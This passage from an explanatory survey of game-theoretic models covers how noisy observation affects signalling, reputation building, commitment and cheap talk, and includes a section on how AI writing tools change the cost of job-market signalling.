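| 2.57 | 9.8 | 8% | 0.46 |
| 2.10 | 9.0 | 5% | 0.44 |
| 1.75 | 8.5 | 3% | 0.40 |
| Near 0 | 7.8 | Near 0 | 0.28 |

In the first row, no bad type makes an effort to imitate. As the error begins to shrink, the first bad types to imitate are almost good enough to approve, so they do little harm, and the observer gains because fewer agents pass by luck. The observer's payoff peaks at an average error of about 2.6. Below that, luck matters so little that reducing it further gains the observer little, while each new imitator goes from almost certain rejection to almost certain approval. With hardly any noise left, about 45% of the agents approved are bad types. An observer who could see types directly would get a payoff of 0.80.

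Si and Zhou call this decline the pitfall of precision. A sharper test still makes it easier to tell good types from very bad ones, who don't bother to try, but harder to tell good types from moderately bad ones.

In Si and Zhou's simulations, the pitfall also appears when the cost of effort rises with the square of effort rather than linearly, and when agents simply choose between effort and no effort, as in the worked example. It depends on additional bad types switching from little effort to a lot. Si and Zhou also cite a related finding by Ekmekci and colleagues for an observer who learns about an agent gradually.

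On average, agents favor precision more than the observer does. When the test is already precise, making it more precise raises both the approval rate and the agents' average payoff, though the lowest types lose. In the two-type example above, by contrast, both types have lower net payoffs at a precision of 0.9 than at 0.7, because the observer rejects more of the agents with good signals.

If two groups of equally able applicants take tests of different precision, and both tests are precise enough for the pitfall to apply, the group with the noisier test is approved less often. But an employer who had to commit in advance to inviting one group would prefer the one with the noisier test, because fewer of its bad types would prepare.

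Si and Zhou suggest that the pitfall could be one reason universities have made standardised tests optional, though they note other work that attributes the change to social pressure on colleges.

### A standard set in advance

An observer who anticipates this problem might choose a less precise test, but the choice has to be public and binding. If the observer chooses in private, it will always prefer the most precise test, because agents have already decided how hard to try and precision can then only help. Agents expect this, so the observer ends up with the payoff it wanted to avoid.

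The observer does better by committing in advance to a higher standard than it would choose after seeing the signals, one high enough that no bad type finds it worthwhile to try. More precise signals then encourage only good types, so the observer's payoff always rises with precision. The drawback is that the high standard also keeps out many good types.

A similar promise works in the worked example. At q = 0.9, suppose the observer promises to accept slightly fewer than 62.5% of good signals. Imitation then has a slightly negative net payoff, so no bad type imitates. Good types still behave well, because the effort lowers their payoff by only 0.3. The observer nets about 0.47 per agent, compared with 0 in the equilibrium without a promise, even though it accepts good signals at practically the same rate in both cases. The promise is necessary because, with no imitators, a good signal gives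 an agent a reputation of 0.9, and an observer who hadn't promised otherwise would accept every good signal. Bad types would foresee that and imitate.

With the promise in place, accuracy becomes valuable again. The observer nets 0.375 at an accuracy of 0.75 and 0.50 at an accuracy of 1.

Competition among agents can take the place of a promise. If two people apply for a job that the employer has to fill, the employer will pick the one with the better signal, whatever it promised beforehand, so a bad type can't get in just by clearing a low standard. Si and Zhou show that with almost no noise the better applicant wins almost every time. They expect a fixed quota of places to help in the same way.

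### Why the models disagree

Much depends on whether the observer makes a yes-or-no decision. Si and Zhou describe a contrasting case in which the agent's reward is the observer's estimate of its type, and each type has a level of effort it would choose anyway. In equilibrium every type exceeds its natural level by the same amount,

k = ω² / (ω² + 1/ρ²)

where ω is the standard deviation of types and 1/ρ is that of the error. If both are 1, everyone adds 0.5. If the error is only a third as large, everyone adds 0.9. More precision therefore leads to more wasteful effort, but the observer knows how much everyone adds and can allow for it. Its estimates capture half of the variance in types in the first case and 90% in the second. No pitfall appears, because nobody switches from doing nothing to doing a lot.

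The number of types also matters. The reward changes smoothly both in this case and in Bilancini and Boncinelli's, but small noise prevents separation only in theirs. When there are only a few widely spaced types, as in their case, a good type can weaken its signal slightly and still look like a good type, whereas with a type at every level the same cut makes the agent look slightly worse. Having many types also makes the pitfall less severe. In the worked example all bad types have the same costs, so they imitate until the observer gains nothing from accepting. In Si and Zhou's model the worst bad types don't find the effort worthwhile, so the observer keeps part of its gain.

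Si and Zhou focus on an observer who would reject everyone without evidence. If the observer's prior is instead optimistic enough, the only equilibrium in their model is for the observer to approve everyone and for nobody to make an effort, whatever the level of noise.

Truyts finds that the prior also matters when the observer has a second source of information that the agent can't influence, such as a psychometric test given to job applicants. A more accurate test reduces costly signalling only when the prior is high enough. That result fits Thorstein Veblen's suggestion in 1899 that people in cities spend more on display than farmers do because strangers have no other way of judging them. At low priors, a more accurate test leads to more signalling. A plausible reason is that an observer who is almost sure an agent is bad will hardly react to a noisy signal alone, but a favourable test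 result creates enough doubt for the signal to make a difference. The change in signalling can leave the observer with less accurate beliefs than before the test improved.

### When agents choose their own noise

A bad type for which imitation isn't worthwhile may still improve its chances of passing as good by luck. An incompetent money manager can take large risks with a client's savings and hope for a spectacular year. Espinosa and Ray (2018), in *Noisy Agents*, study an observer who decides whether to keep an agent without knowing its type. A good type's results are better on average. Neither type can change its average, but each can give up some of its payoff to make its results more or less variable. The observer sees the result but not how much risk produced it.

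Suppose the observer keeps anyone whose result is above a pass mark set between the average results of good and bad types. A good type would usually pass, so it wants less noise, since noise could push its result below the mark. A bad type would usually fail and so wants more noise, as Espinosa and Ray explain. But if bad types take more risk, they produce most of the extreme results, including the extremely good ones, and keeping everyone above the mark no longer makes sense.

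Suppose good types average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and bad types average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. An observer who starts with even odds and keeps anyone more likely to be good than bad should keep agents whose results fall between about −0.2 and 2.8. A result of 4 is six times as likely to come from a bad type, so it lowers an agent's reputation from 0.5 to 0.14. If both types had the same amount of noise, a result of 4 would raise the agent's reputation instead.

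Espinosa and Ray prove that a simple pass mark is almost never an equilibrium when agents control their own noise. In the equilibrium they consider most reasonable, the observer keeps agents with moderately good results and distrusts results that seem too good to be true. Sometimes there is also an equilibrium in which good types take the larger risks, and the observer keeps agents with extreme results and dismisses those in the middle. Espinosa and Ray call this outcome strange and identify conditions that rule it out.

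The argument assumes that nobody can alter a result after it occurs. A manager who could hide part of an enormous gain would report a moderate one instead, so the observer would have no reason to distrust high returns in particular.

### When AI makes imitation cheaper

AI writing tools make it easier for a weak applicant to produce a strong cover letter. The letter becomes a poorer guide to the applicant, but not because of added noise, since the employer can read it as accurately as before. Easier imitation gives a bad type more reason to imitate, whereas noise reduces that incentive.

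In the worked example at q = 0.7, bad types did not imitate good ones only because good conduct cost them 0.5 and was worth 0.4. If a new tool cuts their cost to 0.35, about 42% of them imitate, and the observer's payoff falls from 0.25 to 0. The range of accuracies that deters bad types but not good ones shrinks from 0.65–0.75 to 0.65–0.675. If the tool made the two types' costs equal, the range would disappear.

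The observer may respond by demanding more of the signal. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models applicants who can buy AI help that the employer can't detect. The help saves all applicants effort, but saves low-ability applicants the most. In Spence's example, where passing for a good type is worth 1, one unit of the signal deters bad types from imitating good ones and costs good types 0.5. Suppose AI reduces the cost per unit to 0.4 for bad types and 0.3 for good ones, including the price of the tool. Deterring bad types then takes 2.5 units, which cost good types 0.75. The employer still identifies everyone correctly, but signaling costs good types more than it did without AI.

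The signal can also fail altogether. A low-ability applicant with AI may need less effort to improve a letter than a high-ability applicant writing unaided, so a slightly better letter is no evidence of ability. To stand out, the stronger applicant would need a far better letter, and if that takes more effort than the recognition is worth, everyone submits letters of the same quality.

Vaccari's model includes a second kind of evidence that AI can't easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. Suppose one unit of the trial costs bad types 1 and good types 0.3, and the employer has room for 0.6 units per applicant. The trial then provides 0.6 of the cost needed to deter bad types, and the letter has to provide only the remaining 0.4, which takes one unit of the letter. The total cost to good types is 0.48, compared with 0.75 for the letter alone. If the employer had room for a full unit,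 the trial would be enough by itself and would cost good types 0.3.

More room for such trials doesn't always improve information, because the company that sells the AI tool can react. In some cases it stops selling to high-ability applicants, who were revealing their ability, and starts selling to low-ability ones, who use the tool to blend in. Competition can prevent this if two or more companies already have the same technology. They then compete the price down to the cost of computing, and applicants' signals fully reveal their ability. But the cost of developing the technology may keep the second company out.

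Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, consider early-career work that also builds skill. Workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own. In the equilibrium they focus on, the market still learns everyone's ability, but purchases by less able workers raise the standard that more able workers must meet. Unless AI is very cheap, the most able workers buy none and work harder than they would without it. If the submitted work has no value in itself, as with a student's essay, no worker gains from access to AI in this equilibrium, and many lose.

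The outcome changes if workers can also sell what they produce on the side. Once AI is cheap and plentiful, what workers submit no longer depends on their effort, and everyone puts in too little effort to build skill. Cetemen and Ozdenoren also cite field evidence from Cui and colleagues that the link between the quality of cover letters and employers' callbacks fell by half after an AI writing tool arrived. Employers gave more weight to applicants' work histories.

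## What does noise do to a reputation built over time?

An agent that will deal with many observers has a further reason to behave well, because each observer can learn how the agent treated earlier ones. A bad type may give up some gain now to be trusted later. Noise affects how fast observers learn and how much a bad type loses when it finally cheats.

### Behaving well in order to cheat later

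The first models of this behaviour were about intimidation rather than honesty. In Reinhard Selten's chain-store game, an established firm has branches in many towns, and a rival in each town decides in turn whether to enter. Fighting a rival with low prices costs the firm more than sharing the market. In the last town, the firm has no later rivals to deter, so it shares. The rival in the town before can foresee this, so fighting there is pointless too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the firm never fights.

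Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a little doubt about the firm's payoffs. If rivals think the firm might be one that likes fighting, an ordinary firm gains by fighting early because rivals may then mistake it for that kind. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, likewise found that a costly price war against early entrants can be rational because it deters later ones. A firm that always fights is a *commitment type*, an agent that acts the same way whatever its incentives.

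The same logic applies to honesty. As before, half of all agents are good and the acceptance threshold is 0.6. Good agents always honour trust. A bad agent is now an opportunist that earns 1 by honouring trust, 2 by betraying it and 0 if it isn't trusted. It meets two observers, and the second sees what it did to the first.

An opportunist always betrays in the second round, so the second observer wants to trust only good types. If no opportunist honoured trust in the first round, any agent that did would be taken for good, so an opportunist could earn 1 by honouring trust and then 2 by betraying the second observer. If every opportunist honoured trust in the first round, an agent that had done so would still have a reputation of 0.5, and the second observer would refuse. In equilibrium, two-thirds of opportunists honour trust in the first round. This raises the reputation of an agent that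 has honoured trust to exactly 0.6, and the second observer accepts such an agent half the time. An opportunist then earns an average total of 2 whether it honours or betrays trust in the first round.

Trust needs a much smaller share of good types when there are more rounds. With two rounds left, an agent needs a reputation of only 0.36 to be trusted, because enough opportunists will honour trust to raise the overall chance of fair treatment to 0.6. Each additional round multiplies the required reputation by 0.6, so with ten rounds left it is 0.006. If 1% of agents are good and there are 100 rounds, every opportunist honours trust for the first 90. If there are no good types, nobody trusts anyone in any round, for the same reason as in Selten's game.

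### The same game with noise

Now suppose the second observer gets a report of the first round with accuracy q. An opportunist that honours trust gives up half of what it can win from the second observer, just as bad types in the single-encounter example gave up half the value of acceptance by behaving well. The equilibrium at q = 0.9 is therefore the same, with 62.5% of opportunists honouring trust and the second observer accepting 62.5% of good reports. An opportunist that betrays at once gets 2 from the first observer, and the 10% chance of a false good report raises its expected total to 2.125.

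| Accuracy | Opportunists who honour trust in round one | Good reports accepted | Opportunist's total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 50% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 2.125 |
| 0.8 | 56% | 83% | 2.33 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 100% | 2.5 |
| Below 0.75 | None | None | 0 |

Opportunists gain from moderate noise because some betrayals go unnoticed. At 0.75, the second observer has to accept every good report to make honouring trust worthwhile, and the table gives the largest share of opportunists who can honour trust without pushing the reputation below 0.6. Below 0.75, opportunists lose more by honouring trust than they can gain, so all of them would betray the first observer. The first observer foresees this and refuses. The second then has no report and refuses too.

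This collapse depends on the prior. If 70% of agents were good, the first observer would accept without any evidence. At an accuracy of 0.6, an agent's reputation would still be 0.61 after a bad report, so the second observer would accept too, and an opportunist could betray both and earn 4. With perfect reports, it would earn only 3, by honouring trust once and then betraying it.

### What a patient agent can guarantee itself

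Drew Fudenberg and David Levine extended the argument to endless games in 1989 and to noisy ones in 1992. In *Reputations in Repeated Games*, Mailath and Samuelson (2013) explain these results with the example of a firm that serves a new customer each period. The firm chooses high or low effort, and the customer chooses a customised or a standard product.

| | Customised product | Standard product |
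|---|---|---|
| High effort | Firm 2, customer 3 | Firm 0, customer 2 |
| Low effort | Firm 3, customer 0 | Firm 1, customer 1 |

Low effort always saves the firm 1, and customers want the customised product only if they think high effort is more likely than not. If everyone knows the firm's payoffs and sees its effort, a patient firm may get any average payoff between 1 and 2. Fudenberg and Levine showed that if there is any chance, however small, that the firm is a commitment type that always exerts high effort, a patient enough ordinary firm gets nearly 2 in every equilibrium.

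The proof relies on counting how many times high effort can surprise customers. Suppose customers start with a 1% belief that the firm is the commitment type, and an ordinary firm always makes a high effort. A customer who chooses the standard product must think high effort is no more likely than low effort, so seeing high effort at least doubles the belief in the commitment type. Six doublings raise that belief from 1% to 64%, and once it passes one half, every customer chooses the customised product. At most six customers therefore choose the standard product, whichever equilibrium the firm is in.

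With noisy reports each surprise carries less evidence. If a report on the firm's effort has accuracy q, a customer who chose the standard product learns on average at least

d = q ln(2q) + (1−q) ln(2(1−q))

and the expected number of such customers is at most ln(1/μ)/d, where μ is the initial belief in the commitment type. For μ = 1% the limits are:

| Accuracy | Most customers who choose the standard product |
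|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 12.5 on average |
| 0.67 | 81 on average |
| 0.55 | 920 on average |

These numbers don't depend on how patient the firm is, so only a patient enough firm can ignore the delay. Suppose the firm values each period at 99% of the one before. With perfect reports it can guarantee itself about 1.88. At an accuracy of two-thirds the same method guarantees only 0.37, which is useless because the firm could get 1 by never making an effort. To restore the original guarantee, the firm would have to be about 14 times as patient.

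Mailath and Samuelson point out that noise makes reputation more valuable in another sense. A firm that everyone knows to be ordinary makes an effort only if bad reports lose it future business, and with noise it gets some bad reports even when it behaves well. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, gives the most such a firm can earn. If both kinds of error are equally likely and reports have accuracy q, the limit is 2 − (1−q)/(2q−1), or 1 if that is larger. This is 1.875 at an accuracy of 0.9 and 1 at two-thirds. A small chance of being the commitment type can therefore add as much as 0.125 in the first case and 1 in the second.

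The guarantee requires customers to receive evidence about the firm's effort even when they don't trust the firm. In Mailath and Samuelson's purchase game, a customer who doesn't buy sees no evidence. This allows an equilibrium in which nobody ever buys and the firm earns 0, even though it may be the commitment type. Similarly, the two-round game breaks down below 0.75 because an agent that nobody trusts can't produce a record.

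### Why a false reputation wears out

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) shows that an ordinary firm can't forever keep a false reputation as a commitment type if observers see its conduct only through noisy signals.

If an ordinary firm imitated the commitment type permanently, customers would eventually expect high effort from either type and attribute any bad report to bad luck. Bad reports would then no longer hurt the firm, so it would start to reduce its effort. But a firm that does this even occasionally gets slightly worse reports than a commitment type, and over enough customers the difference becomes detectable. The only stable outcome for an ordinary firm is that customers' belief that it is the commitment type falls to zero with probability 1.

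When reports are noisy, a first lapse does little damage to a strong reputation. If the firm's reputation is 0.99, reports are 90% accurate and customers expect an ordinary firm to make little effort, one bad report lowers the reputation only to 0.92. A second lowers it to 0.55 and a third to 0.12. Without noise, a single lapse would immediately reveal that the firm is ordinary, and fear of this can keep an ordinary firm honest forever.

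This result is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee because the guarantee concerns the firm's total payoff from the start, and a patient firm can profit from a false reputation for a very long time before losing it. The result assumes that both good and bad reports are possible whatever the firm does, and that enough reports would reveal how it behaves. It also applies only to conduct the firm would abandon if it had no reputation to protect.

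### Keeping a reputation at stake

A good type can also stop trying once its reputation is secure. In a 2001 model by Mailath and Samuelson, which Wolitzky presents in *Reputation in Markets* (2024), competent firms can choose to make an effort and inept firms can't. Customers pay what they expect the product to be worth. A competent firm makes an effort to distinguish itself from an inept one, whereas Fudenberg and Levine's ordinary firm tries to look like a better type than it is.

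Suppose the product works 90% of the time with effort and 50% without, and customers initially think the firm is equally likely to be competent or inept. If competent firms make an effort, ten successes in a row raise the firm's reputation to 0.997. A failure then lowers it only to 0.986, so the firm has little reason to keep making an effort. Once customers foresee this, a good reputation loses its value, because a competent firm that makes no effort is no better than an inept one. The firm therefore makes no effort even at the start, at least in equilibria where its behaviour depends only on its current reputation.

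Now suppose that in each period the firm has a 10% chance of changing hands without customers noticing, and that half of all new owners are competent. An endless run of successes then raises the firm's reputation only to just under 0.9, and a failure cuts it to 0.62. If effort costs the owner little enough, there is an equilibrium in which a competent owner always makes an effort. Too much turnover doesn't help, because if the owner changed every period, customers could learn nothing about the current owner from the firm's record. At every rate of turnover, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody makes an effort.

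Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns, from 1982, shows most simply how noise weakens effort. A worker's output is the sum of ability, effort and random error. Nobody knows the worker's ability, not even the worker, and each year employers pay what they expect the worker to produce. Extra effort now raises output, which employers partly take for ability, so it raises later pay. After t years the weight of any one year's output in their estimate is

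1 / (t + R)

where R is the variance of the error divided by the variance of ability. If the two are equal, an extra unit of output in the first year raises the second year's pay by a half. If the error has three times the standard deviation of ability, R is 9 and the increase is only a tenth. Noise reduces the weight in every later year as well, so the worker makes less effort throughout.

Employers in this model know how much effort to expect and allow for it when they judge a worker's ability, so a worker who put in less would look less able than they are. Effort fades over a career as employers become surer of the worker's ability. If ability keeps changing, some effort continues indefinitely, and workers put in more when the changes are larger relative to the noise.

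Wolitzky contrasts two kinds of evidence in a later model by Simon Board and Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn, where a firm's quality depends on its past investment. If the only news is an occasional breakthrough that proves high quality, firms invest when their reputation is low and stop when it is high. The pattern reverses when the only news is an occasional breakdown that proves low quality, because firms then invest to protect a high reputation but not to repair a low one. Concern for reputation can even lead honest agents to do the wrong thing, as in Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki's model of a car mechanic.

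### How much of the record observers see

In most of these models, every observer sees the whole history of reports. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, considers buyers who see only how many times a seller exerted high or low effort in its last K sales, as with the six-month rating counts that eBay used to show. He assumes that effort reduces the seller's payoff by less when buyers trust the seller. A patient seller can then secure the payoff of a commitment type, even if K is 1 and what buyers see is slightly noisy.

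Longer records can make buyers worse off. Suppose buyers see a seller's last K sales, and the seller shirks once every K sales. A buyer who sees the one lapse knows that the seller isn't the commitment type, but thinks the chance that it will shirk this time is only about 1/K. A buyer who requires a 60% chance of fair treatment would refuse when K is 2 and accept when K is 3, so with the longer record the seller can shirk regularly and keep its customers. Buyers are sure of a nearly optimal outcome only when K is below some limit.

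In many markets, buyers learn mainly from what earlier buyers chose. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (Pei 2020) examines a market where each buyer sees all previous purchases but only a few of the seller's past actions. A patient seller can then fail to benefit from building a reputation. In the bad equilibria, high effort today gives the seller only a small chance of winning the next buyer's trust, but that is enough to motivate a patient seller. The more patient the seller is, the less buyers' choices need to respond to its conduct, and the less later buyers learn from those choices. In Pei's model, certificates that only high-quality goods can obtain solve the problem even if inspectors check just a small fraction of the goods, but warnings about low-quality goods are not enough on their own.

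Agents may also choose which evidence to show. *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence* (Bird and Frug, 2026) studies an agent who receives two independent, genuine readings each period and must disclose one. Whether the observer eventually learns the agent's type, as with the repeated readings discussed earlier, depends on how accurate the readings are. Suppose each reading is correct with probability q. A good type that discloses a bad reading whenever it has one still shows a good reading with probability q². A bad type that discloses a good reading whenever it has one does so with probability 1 − q². If q² is no more than 1 − q², which requires q to be about 0.707 or less, the two types can produce identical streams of reports.

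At an accuracy of 0.8, the observer eventually learns the agent's type whatever the agent does, but at 0.6 it may never learn it. With a prior of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.6, there is an equilibrium in which the observer ends up permanently accepting nearly 83% of agents, including all the good types and about two-thirds of the bad ones. The agents build their reputation with favourable readings, then make their reports uninformative once the observer accepts them, so that nothing can reverse the decision. This outcome requires both noise and selection, because perfectly accurate readings would leave nothing to select, and an observer who saw both noisy readings every time would learn the agent's type.

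### When only the agent's type matters to the observer

Fudenberg and Levine's customers benefit from high effort no matter who makes it. But a venture capitalist looking at a startup's subscriber numbers wants to know whether the business is viable, and has no use for subscribers gained by expensive promotions. In *Learning from Manipulable Signals*, Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues (2022) study the venture capitalist's situation and find that too much transparency can harm the observer.

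In the model, the performance of a viable startup grows at a steady average rate with random fluctuations around it. An unviable startup doesn't grow on its own, but it can secretly pay to match some or all of that growth rate. From time to time the investor gets a chance to withdraw, and takes it if the startup's reputation has fallen below a cutoff. The measure of transparency is the ratio of the growth rate to the size of the fluctuations.

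An unviable startup that cares little about the future never boosts its performance. A more patient one does so mostly when its reputation is close to the cutoff, where a little more growth is most likely to keep investors funding it. Expected performance can therefore improve just before investors pull out. Ekmekci and colleagues suggest that this may help explain the impressive figures from Luckin Coffee, Theranos and WeWork shortly before they lost their funding.

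If the investor rarely has a chance to withdraw, an unviable startup never boosts its performance very aggressively, and a clear enough signal soon reveals its type. If the chances are frequent, the investor's payoff rises and then falls as the signal improves. The investor learns nothing from a useless signal, and nothing useful from a nearly perfect one, because a startup that stopped boosting would reveal its type almost at once and so it boosts heavily. This effect over time is similar to the pitfall of precision in a single encounter. Some delay in the investor's decisions may help because it gives the startup less reason to manipulate the figures.

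Patience also hurts the investor. When both sides become extremely patient, and the startup does so at least as fast as the investor, an unviable startup boosts its performance almost all the time and the investor learns nothing useful. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, by contrast, patience leads an ordinary firm to give its customers good service. In the two-round trust game, the first observer benefits when opportunists imitate trustworthy agents by honouring trust, but the second risks being deceived by them.

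### When observers misjudge the noise

In the models so far, observers know how noisy their evidence is. Vong considers customers who are slightly wrong about this. Suppose a firm that makes a high effort gets good reports 90% of the time. Customers know this about ordinary firms, but they believe a commitment type would get good reports 91% of the time, perhaps because they expect it to have exceptional quality control. If a firm always makes a high effort, 90% of its reports are good, which fits an ordinary firm making a high effort slightly better than it fits a commitment type. Customers therefore gradually lose their belief that the firm is a commitment type.

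Vong proves that such mistakes, however small, can remove the whole benefit of reputation. A very patient ordinary firm could then earn no more than it would if everyone knew its type, which is 1.875 here instead of nearly 2. The benefit remains if customers' idea of a commitment type matches some pattern of reports that the firm can produce.

For very small mistakes, this conclusion is hard to reconcile with the counting argument. Customers who choose the standard product expect a good report at most half the time. If the firm gets good reports 90% of the time, its record is far closer to that of a commitment type that gets them 91% of the time than to what these customers expect. Each such customer therefore sharply raises the belief that the firm is the commitment type. When customers expect high effort from ordinary firms too, this belief falls so slowly that halving its odds takes about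 1,200 customers. In the long run, then, at most about one customer in 600 can choose the standard product, and a patient firm that always makes a high effort earns at least 1.99.

The weak point may be the third step of Vong's proof, which treats customers who make few mistakes on average as no more useful to the firm than customers who make none. If customers judged the firm on long batches of reports, the firm would have reason to make an effort through most of each batch, and customers would rarely punish it for chance errors. They would make mistakes only in the few periods when the firm made less effort, yet the firm could earn more than 1.875.

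Larger misjudgements reduce what the firm can guarantee itself. If customers expected a commitment type to get good reports 99% of the time, the same calculation would allow up to 39% of customers to choose the standard product, and the guarantee would fall to about 1.2. If they expected 99.9%, the firm would have no useful guarantee, because the ordinary rate of bad luck would count so heavily against a firm that never shirked.

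## Who gains and who loses when observation is noisy?

Noise gives some agents a better reputation than they deserve and others a worse one. If the observer knows how noisy its evidence is, these errors cancel out on average. Suppose first that agents can't influence the signal, as with a blush. An agent's reputation after a signal s is

P(good and s) / P(s)

An agent's reputation after signal s is P(good | s). Multiplying this by P(s), the probability of the signal, gives P(good and s), and summing over all possible signals gives the prior, P(good). The average reputation across all agents therefore equals the prior, however noisy the signal.

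Suppose a good worker is worth 1 to an employer and a bad one 0, and each worker's pay equals their reputation. Total pay is then the same whatever the signal's accuracy q, and noise only moves some of it from good workers to bad ones. If half the workers are good, a good worker gets a reputation of q with probability q and a reputation of 1 − q with probability 1 − q, so their expected pay is q² + (1−q)².

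| Accuracy | Good type's expected pay | Bad type's expected pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For any prior μ, a good type's expected pay is μ + V/μ and a bad type's is μ − V/(1−μ), where V is the variance of reputations across all agents. Noise reduces V, so good types lose and bad types gain. The rarer type's expected pay changes more. If 80% of workers are good and accuracy falls from 1 to 0.9, a good type's expected pay falls from 1 to 0.91, while a bad type's rises from 0 to 0.37.

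The average can differ from the prior if the observer misjudges the noise. Suppose 80% of workers are good and the employer believes a signal is 90% accurate when it is only 70% accurate. Bad readings then occur more often than the employer expects, and the employer gives each one too much weight. Average pay falls to 0.72.

### When the observer can only accept or refuse

An observer who can only accept or refuse an agent treats all reputations above its threshold alike, so noise can change how many agents it accepts. The table shows this for the usual stakes and for a more forgiving case, where the observer gains 3 by accepting a good agent and loses 2 by accepting a bad one. Half the agents are good, and an agent of either type gains 1 if accepted.

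| Observer's stakes | Accuracy | Good type's payoff | Bad type's payoff | Observer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 2, loses 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gains 3, loses 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.25 |
| | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

With the usual stakes, bad types do best when accuracy is 0.6, where 40% of them can pass as trustworthy. With any more noise, the observer refuses everyone.

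In the forgiving case the threshold is 0.4, so the observer would accept everybody if it had no signal. At an accuracy of 0.7, a bad reading lowers an agent's reputation to 0.3, and the observer refuses the agent. At an accuracy of 0.55, a bad reading lowers it only to 0.45, so the observer accepts everybody. Both types do better than at 0.7, including good types who would have been refused after an unlucky reading. The observer does worse, getting only what it would get with no signal.

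The observer never gains from noise in this table. Si and Zhou cite David Blackwell's 1951 result, which is a general one of this kind. An observer with an accurate signal could always scramble or ignore it, so having the signal can't hurt. This reasoning no longer applies once agents adjust their behaviour to the signal's accuracy.

### Noise can save or add to signalling costs

Average reputation equals the prior even when agents choose how to behave, as long as the observer correctly anticipates their behaviour. So if pay equals reputation, signalling can't raise agents' average pay, and whatever they spend on it is a loss to them as a group.

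Suppose behaving well costs a good type 0.3 and a bad type 0.5, as before, but pay now equals reputation. If only good types behave well, doing so raises an agent's expected reputation by (2q − 1)², where q is the signal's accuracy. When q is 0.8, the increase is 0.36, which is enough to motivate good types but not bad ones. Good types expect pay of 0.68 and net 0.38, while bad types expect 0.32. When q is 0.7, the increase is only 0.16, so nobody behaves well and everyone gets 0.5. Both types are better off with the noisier signal, and the employer breaks even either way. If the employer could use the information, for example to give each worker a suitable job, it would be worse off with the noisier signal.

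Noise can help the observer too if it stops bad types from imitating good ones, which is why everyone in the earlier effort example did better at an accuracy of 0.7 than at 0.9. Less precise tests may also help students. Si and Zhou describe a 2025 model of college admissions by Krishna and colleagues, in which giving students with different scores the same result can make every student better off because they put less effort into competing. The colleges never benefit, because precise scores already match the best students with the best colleges.

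Noise raises costs when agents can respond to it by producing more evidence. In the earlier example of repeated readings, a good type needed 2.5 tests on average at an accuracy of 0.9 and 15 at 0.7. If each test costs the agent 0.02, the average cost rises from 0.05 to 0.30. Noise can also encourage people with little chance of success to apply. In Adda and Ottaviani's model of research grants, where applying is costly and the budget is fixed, noisier evaluation leads more people to apply.

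### Why unreliable messages can carry more information

Noise can make cheap talk more informative, where cheap talk is economists' term for messages that have no direct effect on payoffs. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, trace the idea to an example by the game theorist Roger Myerson in which a carrier pigeon arrives only half the time.

The payoffs in this version are made up. Local demand is equally likely to be high or low. A branch manager knows which it is, and head office decides what to do with the branch. Each cell gives the manager's payoff first and head office's second.

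| Demand | Expand | Leave alone | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 6 | 0, 4 | −1, 0 |
| Low | 1, 0 | 2, 4 | 0, 5 |

If messages always arrived, a manager who admitted that demand was low would lose the branch. The manager would therefore always report high demand, and head office would ignore the report and leave the branch alone.

With the pigeon, the manager sends a message only when demand is high. If the message arrives, head office expands the branch. If nothing arrives, the chance that demand is high and the pigeon got lost is only one in three, so head office leaves the branch alone. A manager facing low demand is happy with that decision and has no reason to lie. Head office's average payoff rises from 4 to 4.5, and the manager's from 1 to 1.5.

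In Blume and colleagues' model, an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A decision maker wants to choose an action equal to that number, and the adviser wants an action 0.1 higher. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen action and the one they wanted. Without noise, the adviser can credibly reveal only whether the number is above or below 0.3. The decision maker chooses 0.65 if it is above and 0.15 if it is below, and loses 0.0308 on average.

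If a random message replaces one message in 126, the adviser can distinguish three ranges of the number, with boundaries at 0.04 and 0.32. When the number is below 0.04, the adviser picks a message at random from almost all the available messages. Each of the other two ranges has a single message, so an error almost certainly looks like a report from the lowest range.

On receiving such a report, the decision maker allows for a one-in-six chance of error and chooses 0.10. Without the noise it would choose 0.02. An adviser with a number near 0.04 wants about 0.14, so it would then rather claim to be in the middle range and get 0.18. With the noise, the honest report gets 0.10, which is close enough to 0.14 for the adviser to accept.

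The decision maker's average loss falls to 0.0300. The finer reports alone would reduce it by 0.0028, but the information lost through errors adds back 0.0004, and not knowing which messages are errors adds another 0.0015. In equilibrium, the adviser always loses exactly 0.01 more than the decision maker, so both gain equally from the noise.

Blume and colleagues prove that a small enough amount of noise can help both sides whenever the adviser's bias is below 0.5, except at isolated values such as 1/8 and 1/18. When the bias is between 0.25 and 0.5, communication is impossible without noise but possible with it. To gain from noise, the two sides have to settle on a suitable equilibrium among the many that noise creates.

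Si and Zhou point out that the mechanism depends on the sender sometimes wanting a low response, so it is absent when agents always want approval. If messages don't directly affect payoffs and both types want acceptance, both send whichever message gets them accepted most often, so the message carries no information with or without noise.

### When a good agent acts badly to look good

Noise makes the branch manager more honest. In *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003), an honest agent's desire to look good destroys all the value of dealing with that agent. Wolitzky tells the story with a car mechanic as the agent.

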